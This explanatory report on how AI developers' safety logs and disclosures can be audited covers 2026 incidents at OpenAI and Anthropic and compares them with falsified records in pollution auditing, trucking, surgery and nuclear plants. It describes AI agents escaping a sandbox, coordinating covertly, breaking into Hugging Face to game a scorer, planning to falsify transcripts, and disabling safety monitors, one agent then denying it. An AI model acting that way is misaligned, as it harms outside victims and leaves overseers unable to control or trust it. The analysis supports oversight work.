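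Agreement was clearly positive for all but one combination of scanner and model. The exception, a scanner for tool failures that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, could barely tell transcripts with tool failures from those without. A company therefore has to test each question with each model, because a scanner that detects one kind of problem reliably may be useless for another. The scanners were more likely to flag transcripts that people had graded as more serious. The study treated the human grades as correct, so any flaw that a scanner caught but people missed counted as a false alarm.

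The design of the question also matters. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that scanners sometimes report content that clearly isn't there. It recommends making them cite the relevant lines, which reduces these false reports and lets a person check the rest quickly. Citations don't help reviewers find violations that the scanner misses, since there is no citation to check.

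The guide also suggests defined grades instead of a yes or no. Its example for refusals has four grades, ranging from an agent that earnestly tries the task to one that persistently refuses and never attempts it. A scanner can stop at the first hit to save money, but an auditor who wants to know how many times something happened must then count another way. The guide warns that scanners often struggle with long outputs such as counts.

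Another recommendation is to give the scanner context that the transcript lacks, such as the intended solution to a task. This helps it recognise cheating, but context can also make it too permissive. Anthropic tested a separate classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, and found that it would have stopped only 7% of the internal research model's actions. One possible reason is its instruction not to block the intended activities of a hacking exercise.

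*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a narrower scanner, which checks whether a model's final answer follows from its reasoning. Its prompt includes an instruction to distinguish ideas the model explored from conclusions it reached, because a model that considers three options and picks one hasn't contradicted itself. Such a scanner would be of limited use for the Mythos 5 transcript, because the actions there were consistent with the stated belief and the problem was the belief itself.

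The researchers tried three models as the reader and chose one for all the systems they compared, so that differences between readers would not look like differences between systems. The same precaution applies to a log that a company reviews every month. If the company changes its reader in June and the number of flags doubles in July, the agents may have become worse, or the new reader may be more sensitive. Running the new reader on May's transcripts would help show which, if the company still has them.

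## Gaps between written and actual practice that records have shown

To find a gap between written and actual practice, someone has to compare what the logs show with a written rule. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several gaps in enough detail for outsiders to attempt that comparison. The companies' records usually established what had happened, though sometimes only months later. They were less useful for explaining why an agent had acted as it did or for ruling out unnoticed harm.

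### Graders that could read the chain of thought

During reinforcement learning, a grader, often another AI model, scores each of the model's attempts at a task. If the grader can read the chain of thought, the model may learn to leave out of it whatever lowers its score. OpenAI says it therefore aims to "avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought".

In 2026, OpenAI reported that some graders had nevertheless had access to the chain of thought during the training of recent models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI built software that detects such access automatically and found the problem by running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. The review mentions no complaint or leak that prompted the search. It also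 doesn't date the affected training, so it's unclear how long OpenAI took to report the problem, but it did so after releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its rule. Training records can show which graders received the chain of thought, so an auditor could use them to disprove a promise that no grader ever did. But OpenAI said only that it aims to avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought, and whether scoring 1.5% of attempts counts as strong is a matter of judgement. OpenAI also published this wording in a post that gives test results for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which means at least part of that model's training came first. An auditor would need the version of the rule that applied during training.

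OpenAI concluded that the grading had probably done little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how much a reader can learn from the model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of the training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

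Redwood mostly agreed and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It was still concerned about things a model writes very rarely. Graders with access agreed with graders without access about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If two such graders disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that access changes 1% of the scores.

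If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, it would have marked down 15 attempts in every million (1.5% × 0.1%; the review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). So few cases would barely change either measurement, but in a very large training run they might be enough to teach the model to stop writing such things. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such statements.

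OpenAI could investigate this by searching early attempts for such statements and checking whether they became rarer. Its staff told Redwood they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The amount of training is also commercially sensitive. Redwood therefore wrote that the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected it to reassure people.

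Anthropic had disclosed a larger error in April 2026, in a risk update on its model Claude Mythos. The software that assigns rewards had access to about 8% of the chains of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had found a separate, smaller error of the same kind near the end of Opus 4.6's training and described it in that model's system card, but had apparently missed the larger one at the time.

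Redwood argued that the smaller error should have led Anthropic to change its development process. That seems right, since checking every training run for this fault would probably have caught the larger error too. Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this one fault. Developers sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, which could pass on unreliable reasoning even if no grader ever reads a chain of thought.

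### Contractor conversations without classifiers

Anthropic first applied the protections in its AI Safety Level 3 standard in May 2025. In its safeguards plan for that standard, the company writes, "We implement real-time classifier guards trained to block uses of concern." Under the same plan, some users may access models without these restrictions.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and that they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of these vendors had no screening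 that could have stopped someone seeking known types of chemical or biological weapons.

The practice would have matched the plan if Anthropic had decided that contractors were among the users who may work without classifiers. But the company had not noticed the gap, so it is hard to say that it had granted them an exemption. A dated waiver that named the contractors and gave a reason would have settled the point. The Next Web does not report that Anthropic called the gap a breach, only that it admitted its February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. As ai.rud.is also notes, the company now says that its February rating of the risk from weapons of known types should have been "low" rather than "very low".

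Because the same setting had stopped the logging of flagged traffic, Anthropic had to review the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same platforms, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

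This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Such an attacker would have been hard to spot, since red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous information. Even if none of the 30 transcripts that were read showed misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could have, at 95% confidence. At 15 minutes each, one person could have read the other 348 in a little over two weeks. The number of harmful conversations the model failed to flag is also unknown.

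Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely to exist. The second conclusion matters more to an auditor, because the February report presented a risk assessment while the gap was still open, and nobody could have found the gap from that report alone.

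The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic found the missing classifiers, but it describes another failure on the same platforms, discovered through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this included Claude Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks.

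Another gap emerged when Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report. Anthropic gave the model access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". The section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but that mechanism had repeatedly failed. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. The review compared the draft with internal records, but it took only 24 minutes and was done by the company's own model, so it can't replace an outside audit.

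### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI meant to run its cybersecurity evaluations in an environment isolated from the public internet and the rest of its own systems, with its agents also isolated from one another. In July 2026, the agents broke out and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report in August with a timeline that begins almost three months earlier.

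| Date in 2026 | What the records show | OpenAI's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known file to a shared internal service | None reported |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents there | None reported |
| About 26 May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team observes an agent doing both |
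| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to an evaluation and find the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage of the shared service | Responders find that agents had gained administrator access, then rebuild and restrict the service; evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None reported |
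| 19 July | A further alert | Responders begin to stop the evaluation the same day |
| 20 July | Evidence links the agents to the break-in | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and takes further containment measures |

OpenAI produced the timeline itself, but says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

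More logging would not have solved this problem, because staff had already seen the message board around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and responders found it again on 27 June. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not know about the board or did not recognise the significance of the messages. After the second alert, OpenAI dealt with the software weakness and reported it to the developer the next day. That was a sensible response to a security flaw, but it did not end the agents' habit of working together against the rules, and they set up a new message board on 8 July.

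An auditor could easily show that staff let the June run continue. It would be harder to show that they broke a rule, because OpenAI was still developing its triggers for escalating such behaviour when it published the report. It has since tightened its procedure for the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. These alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If the system logs the alert, the decision and the pause, an auditor can check whether staff followed this procedure.

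OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail when it made the claim. A page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the agents, and the 27 June alert reached people who decided not to stop them.

Records from two companies eventually linked the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's internal service and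 the same account with the outside service. Hugging Face had in effect kept a second set of records, which OpenAI's agents had less opportunity to alter than those on OpenAI's own systems.

### What the investigators could reconstruct

The outside researchers examined the incident using about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. METR reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments between agents.

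The researchers also traced messages back to the transcripts to work out what the agents were trying to do. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to make the evaluation's scoring software accept a false solution. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they researched how to falsify or delete them. An agent that expects its log to be checked may therefore have a reason to tamper with it.

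The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct those. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times, which METR used to test its method. OpenAI made the copy of the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained extensive access to its infrastructure. METR found no sign that the agents had successfully changed or deleted messages, but could not rule this out because it had no transcripts from the final days. METR also could not run new tests on the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

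OpenAI itself examined part of the earlier period by searching the chains of thought from a training run that had contributed to this model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, so tracking it alone would have missed a sharp rise during training in more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share.

In another, much less well documented case involving OpenAI, Australian authorities alleged in September 2026 that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to a government healthcare portal earlier that year, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026). TechSpot doesn't say exactly when the access happened or describe the records behind the allegation, so the case adds little to a comparison of delays.

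### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI has said that it monitors "all internal deployments that use tools". On 20 October 2026, it disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding tasks. The Straits Times article *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts on 3 October. It had earlier been told not to send Slack messages and decided that this also covered safety notifications. In the other case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then told the user it had not.

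The Straits Times dates the second incident to 6 October, but according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), that is the day OpenAI discovered it. If The Pulse of NH is right, the monitor may have been missing for longer. OpenAI disclosed both incidents within about two and a half weeks of the first. Neither outlet explains how the company found them.

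An auditor could check the agent's false denial by comparing the code before and after the job. It is harder to establish why the monitor was removed. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. They may have been obeying clumsily or looking for an excuse to avoid monitoring, and their written reasoning might look much the same either way.

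OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". According to TechSpot, it is studying the models' internal activity, rerunning the agents from intermediate points in their work, and building paired tests. One pair might ask an agent to copy a program that contains either a safety monitor or an equally dispensable component with no safety purpose. If the agent removed the monitor much more often than the other component, this would suggest that it tends to avoid monitoring in particular.

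The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that OpenAI had seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several other cases. Without the total number of such launches, readers can't tell whether this is common. Comparing the scheduler's list of jobs with the monitor's results would reveal such cases, whether an agent, an employee or a software fault had switched the monitoring off.

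The written rule also has an exception for evaluations of weaker models, such as those comparable to GPT-6 Luna, where OpenAI does not require this kind of monitoring. TechSpot reports that the company acknowledged a gap in how it enforced the requirement for stronger models. The word "all" in OpenAI's statement could still be accurate if an evaluation doesn't count as a deployment, but many readers would probably assume that it does. OpenAI now plans to require a written safety case for every category of work that includes its monitoring requirements. Software would automatically stop any job that has no valid safety case or doesn't meet its requirements. This would give auditors a list of exceptions to check and make it harder for a job to run outside the rule unnoticed.

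### How long the gaps lasted

The cases differ in how long it took someone to notice the gap, and in what happened next.

| Gap | First known instance | When someone noticed | Publication | What prompted the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's graders could read the chain of thought | During training, date unclear | Date unclear | 2026 | Automated scan of past training runs |
| Anthropic's reward software could read the chain of thought | During training of Opus 4.6 or earlier | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Unclear |
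| Contractor traffic at Anthropic had no biological-weapons classifiers | May 2025 | Apparently April 2026, after about 11 months | 14 August 2026 | Unclear |
| Contractors used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work | Several weeks before the discovery | April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Outside tip |
| OpenAI's agents communicated through a message board | 12 May 2026 | About 26 May, after two weeks | 21 July 2026, as part of the Hugging Face incident | An internal team saw it; later alerts and Hugging Face's records established how serious it was |
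| OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring | 3 October 2026 | By 6 October for the second incident | 20 October 2026 | Unclear |

In the Hugging Face case, staff noticed the message board after about 14 days, but OpenAI took another 55 days to connect its agents to the break-in. It then informed the public within a day. Anthropic took about 11 months to notice its missing classifiers and roughly four more to publish. Better monitoring can shorten the time a company takes to notice a problem. Shortening the time between noticing a problem and recognising its significance requires people who understand what an alert means and have the authority to stop a run. Delays in publication depend mostly on the company's disclosure policy, although it may need some of that time to investigate.

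These dates can't show which company notices problems faster, because the problems weren't equally easy to notice. In October, OpenAI's two agents took action that a programmer could find in the code of a particular job, while Anthropic's missing classifiers produced no alerts or records of flagged traffic.

### Gaps that nobody found or published

All these cases became public only because a company found the gap and somebody disclosed it. Outsiders don't know what share of its gaps a developer finds or what share of those are published, so they can't estimate the total. If a developer found half of its gaps and published half of those, four published gaps would mean 16 in total. If it found only one in ten and still published half, the same four would mean 80. After the Hugging Face attack, The Decoder reported that METR had collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents,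 such as escaping a test environment or inventing results. These cases show that such behaviour is not confined to one accident, but they can't be turned into a rate without the number of agent runs and the chance of detection.

Outside events also contributed to several of the discoveries. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI recognise what its agents had done, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts. An outside tip revealed the contractors' unauthorised access. A sceptic could reasonably infer that logs mostly help companies explain failures that others have already noticed, and that failures without an outside victim stay hidden.

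The accidental grading at OpenAI is good evidence against the stronger version of this view. Nobody outside the company could have noticed that a grader was reading the chain of thought, and no customer would have had a reason to complain, but OpenAI's automated scan found it in the training records. Anthropic had disclosed its own error before OpenAI published, which may have encouraged OpenAI to look. Even so, software that checks every later training run no longer depends on such disclosures.

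The security alerts of 27 June and 5 July are another partial counterexample. Routine monitoring detected the agents' activity before the agents reached Hugging Face, but people misjudged how serious it was. Treating this as a logging failure would lead a company to buy more logging when it needed a better procedure for responding to alerts.

A company can also use gaps reported by outsiders to estimate the recall of its routine checks (the share of gaps they catch), by looking up whether the checks had already flagged each one. The contractors' unauthorised access would count as a miss if Anthropic had no earlier alert about it. The agents' message board would count as detected but not properly handled. The estimate is of little use for gaps like the grading error, which outsiders can't see. For those, a company would have to plant faults in test runs and check whether its software finds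 them.

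## False and empty safety records in other industries

As far as outsiders know, none of the gaps that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved an employee knowingly writing a false safety record. Perhaps nobody did, or perhaps nobody had an independent measurement that would have exposed it. Factories, hospitals, trucking companies and nuclear plants have kept safety logs for decades, and researchers and regulators have been able to check some of those logs against other evidence. They found three kinds of failure:

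- A false record describes something that did not happen, such as a pollution reading that nobody took.
- An empty record shows that someone filled in the form but reveals little about whether they did the work.
- A true record of the wrong thing is accurate but measures something other than the risk that the rule was meant to reduce.

A hash chain would faithfully preserve all three.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

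Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of the work, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

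Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement during 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new scheme and left the other 240 under the old rules. The scheme had four parts:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost of the measurements.
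3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table shows the results for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke.

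| Share of particulate readings | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules: just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Old rules: above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| New scheme: just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

The repeat measurements did not cluster just below the limit, which ruled out the honest explanation for the auditors' cluster, that plants were cleaning up only as far as the law required. They also included more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Apparently some auditors wrote down a number just under the limit even for clean plants, because that was cheaper than measuring. Their records correctly showed these plants as compliant, but the readings were false.

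Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new scheme reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new scheme, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants also responded to the new scheme by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the scheme. This estimate is much less certain than the one for honesty, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it depends partly on a few plants with very high readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator mostly reserved power cuts and closure notices for extreme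 violations, so honest reports put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time. Around three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who repeated the measurements might have begun to collude with the auditors.

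### Letting an instrument write the record

Another approach is to stop relying on people with an interest in the readings to report them. China did this for air quality when it replaced manual reporting with automatic monitors. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring*, researchers studying the change used news reports to find when each of 123 cities, which had 654 monitors in total, had switched.

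Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings at each station just before and after the switch to a new monitor. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Because a new monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, a sudden jump on that date points to a change in measurement or reporting. If the new figures were correct, the old ones had included only about 74% of the pollution (1/1.35).

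Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after the switch. Greenstone and colleagues infer that the earlier figures had led people to spend too little on protecting themselves. The jump alone isn't enough to determine how much of it came from deliberate falsification, because the instruments changed along with the reporting process. The 35% figure is also an average, so it doesn't identify which officials had underreported.

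Automatic monitors can give misleading readings if someone tampers with the air they sample. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the intakes of official monitors to lower the readings. The instruments measured accurately, but the yarn had filtered the air that reached them.

### Accurate hours and more accidents

American truckers have had legal limits on their working hours since the 1930s. *‘Data Driven’ Review*, which discusses a book about surveillance in trucking, notes that drivers, employers and customers have been getting around the limits for just as long. Paper logbooks made this easy. In December 2017, the US government began to require electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and automatically record when the truck is moving. Strict enforcement began in April 2018.

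The limits on truck drivers' hours exist to prevent accidents caused by tired drivers. In 2015, the Department of Transportation predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used accident records and data from about four million roadside inspections to compare carriers of different sizes before the mandate, during light enforcement and during strict enforcement. Many large carriers already used the devices, so the mandate changed more for small ones.

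Drivers complied with the hours rules much more often after the mandate, but accidents did not fall. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reports that accidents rose 11.6% among drivers who owned and operated a single truck and 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks. Citations for unsafe driving increased at carriers of every size, with the largest increases at small and medium-sized carriers that had not used the devices before.

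The researchers attribute this to how drivers are paid. Many earn more when they cover more miles, so once they could no longer extend their hours unnoticed, some drove faster. Criminologists call it offence displacement when better monitoring of one offence pushes people towards another. The electronic log recorded hours more accurately than the paper one, but part of the danger had moved to speed.

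This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial's because nobody assigned the devices at random. Accidents increased at most carriers, including some that had used the devices for years, so heavier traffic or a busier economy may explain part of the rise. The larger increase among small carriers is better evidence that the mandate had an effect, but small carriers may also have differed in other ways. Less fatigue may still have prevented some accidents, since speeding could have cancelled out the benefit. *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*, a later FreightWaves article, reports that the government still couldn't confirm that the mandate had improved safety.

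Even the hours record was only partly automatic. The device detects that the truck is moving, but the driver still enters whether time when the truck was stopped was spent on work or rest. A driver who waits four hours at a loading dock and logs the time as rest adds a false entry to an otherwise accurate record.

### Checklists without the checks

Surgical teams use safety checklists to confirm, for example, the patient's identity and the planned procedure before the first incision. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) compared a children's hospital's records with what observers saw during 142 operations. The records showed 100% compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist, but no team carried out all 13 items, and most completed only about four.

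All 142 of those records were false if the tick meant that the team had completed every item, but true and almost empty if it meant only that the team had used the checklist. Levy and colleagues blamed the poor way the checklist was introduced and did not accuse staff of dishonesty. The study covers one hospital. Staff who can see an observer may be more careful than usual, so ordinary practice could have been worse.

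Hospitals in Colorado reported that surgical safety checklists were standard practice. But trained observers recorded 854 cases at ten of them for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), which found inadequate compliance. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of cases, but observed completion varied widely between studies. Teams performed the last phase, before the patient leaves the room, less than half the time. In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several staff members said that colleagues marked the checklist review as complete when it was not.

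From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required each hospital to publish the share of operations in which the team had used a checklist. A hospital coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether a case counted. Reported compliance across the province was 92% in the three months before publication began and never fell below 98% afterwards. In the first half of 2013, nearly all of the 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%. Figures so close to the maximum are very little help in identifying which hospitals use the checklist well.

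In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues tested whether the checklists had benefited patients at 101 hospitals. For each hospital, they compared operations in a three-month period ending three months before it introduced a checklist with operations in a three-month period starting three months after.

| Outcome | Before (109,341 operations) | After (106,370 operations) |
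|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days, adjusted for patients' characteristics | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications within 30 days, adjusted in the same way | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The estimate for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. In the World Health Organization's 2009 pilot study, deaths had fallen from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The Ontario study covered more than 200,000 operations, enough to detect effects of that size.

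One possible explanation is that teams ticked the form without doing the checks. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) reports that the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted the hospitals' figures in an editorial that accompanied the study. But the checklist may help less than the pilot suggested, perhaps because hospitals in the pilot knew researchers were watching them. Urbach and colleagues did not observe any operations, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Their study also had no control group. Without one, a new measure would normally look better than it is, because surgical results tend to improve over time.

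Urbach and colleagues also discuss a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the surgical checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell only for patients whose checklist was complete. But teams are probably more likely to skip steps in emergencies, when patients are already in greater danger. Urbach and colleagues think this explains much of the difference.

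ECRI (2016), a US patient safety organisation, summarised a study at a children's hospital where adherence to the pre-incision checklist rose from 30% in 2011 to 95% in 2015. A hospital whose records already showed 100% adherence could not have detected such an improvement from those records.

### Nuclear rounds and door records

Operators at nuclear plants walk set rounds each shift, read gauges, look for leaks and write down what they find. Most readings are normal, so an operator who copies the previous shift's numbers will nearly always write something plausible, and a supervisor who reads only the log is unlikely to notice.

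In 1992, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, issued an information notice called *Falsification of Plant Records*. It warned that workers at several plants had recorded checks they had not made. Many of the rooms they were supposed to check had card readers on the doors, installed for security. The door records exposed false entries by showing that an operator's card had not opened a room at the time of a logged reading. The commission has dealt with similar cases since.

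The door system kept a second record of the operators' visits, although nobody had installed it for that purpose. Suppose an operator logs readings from a pump room at 02:00, 04:00 and 06:00, but the door system recorded only one entry, at 01:58. One such night may have an innocent explanation, such as the operator following a colleague through the door. That explanation becomes very hard to believe if the same thing happens on 30 shifts.

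A matching door record is weaker evidence in the operator's favour, because it shows that the operator's card was used at the door but not that anyone read the gauges. If the system also records exits and shows that the operator left a room with 12 gauges after 20 seconds, an investigator has reason to doubt the readings.

These cases show that skilled staff in a heavily regulated industry sometimes invent safety records. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because they came from inspections and investigations rather than a random sample of rounds. Comparing every logged round with the door records would be a better way to estimate the rate, at least for rooms with card readers.

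### Confidential records in aviation

Airlines have had more success getting honest records of how crews depart from procedures. Under flight-data monitoring, an airline regularly downloads data from its aircraft and uses software to search every flight for events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. In the United States, airlines with an approved programme remove information that identifies the crew. Federal rules generally prevent the aviation regulator from using the data to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

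Flight data record what the aircraft did but often not what the crew did. If the pilots skip a checklist and nothing goes wrong, the data may look normal. Line Operations Safety Audits, which researchers at the University of Texas developed with airlines in the 1990s, fill part of this gap. A trained observer sits in the cockpit during ordinary flights, with the crew's consent, and notes threats, errors and how the crew dealt with them. The notes contain no names, and the airline agrees not to use them to discipline anyone.

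*On error management* (Helmreich, 2000) reported results from such audits at three airlines. Just over half of the errors were deliberate departures from procedure, but only about 2% of these had consequences for the flight. Only about 5% of errors came from a lack of skill or knowledge, but more than two-thirds of those had consequences. An airline that only counted departures from procedure would have concentrated on the errors least likely to affect the flight.

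Even so, frequent harmless violations may be a sign that a procedure doesn't fit the work, as with the computer trolleys in the Australian hospital, or that practice is drifting, as it did in the radar aircraft over Iraq. A log that records only accidents would show neither problem until it had caused one.

Continental Airlines carried out audits in 1996 and 2000, and reported better use of checklists and fewer unstable approaches in the second. The airline had also changed its training, and there was no comparison group, so the audits may not explain all of the improvement. Crews could decline to take part and knew when an observer was present, so the true rate of departures from procedure was probably higher than the recorded one.

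Confidentiality in the cockpit and bonuses for accuracy in Gujarat both reduced what people could gain from a flattering record. The Gujarat auditors no longer depended on the plant for their next contract, and the pilots no longer risked punishment when an observer wrote down a mistake. However, people outside the airline can use a record without names only to see how common a violation is, not to check whether a particular crew followed the rules on a particular flight.

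### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators and control what those evaluators may see, which creates a conflict of interest like the one in Gujarat. This could plausibly push findings in the developer's favour. The 29% rate of false compliance is unlikely to carry over, since it came from a market where audits often sold for less than an honest audit cost to carry out, and almost nobody checked the results. A research organisation that publishes its disagreements with developers would also risk its reputation by reporting falsely. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

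Repeat measurements should work well for checking some AI records. Another team can rerun an evaluation if the developer has kept the exact model version, test software and settings, and random variation in the results is easier to handle than changes in a factory's emissions. This method can't check the record of a committee meeting, because nobody can rerun the meeting.

The Chinese result supports automatic logging only if the party being judged doesn't control the instrument. When a developer's own harness writes the log, no clerk can alter the numbers, but the developer still controls the harness. The experimental harness did something similar to the officials with the cotton yarn when it changed failed test results into passes before they reached the log.

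Empty records are the problem most likely to carry over to AI developers, because they require neither dishonesty nor a financial motive. Approvals and decisions on alerts are repetitive work that busy people document by filling in a form. If the fictional developer reported that employees had reviewed 100% of alerts on time for a year, the sensible next step would be to watch some of the reviews. The surgical studies can't be used to predict how many reviews would be careless, because a surgical team under time pressure works very differently from an engineer at a desk.

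Displacement is also plausible, although its size in trucking probably depended on how drivers are paid. Engineers aren't paid per alert, but a 24-hour deadline could still lead them to close difficult alerts quickly instead of investigating them. The log would accurately show shorter waiting times while decisions got worse.

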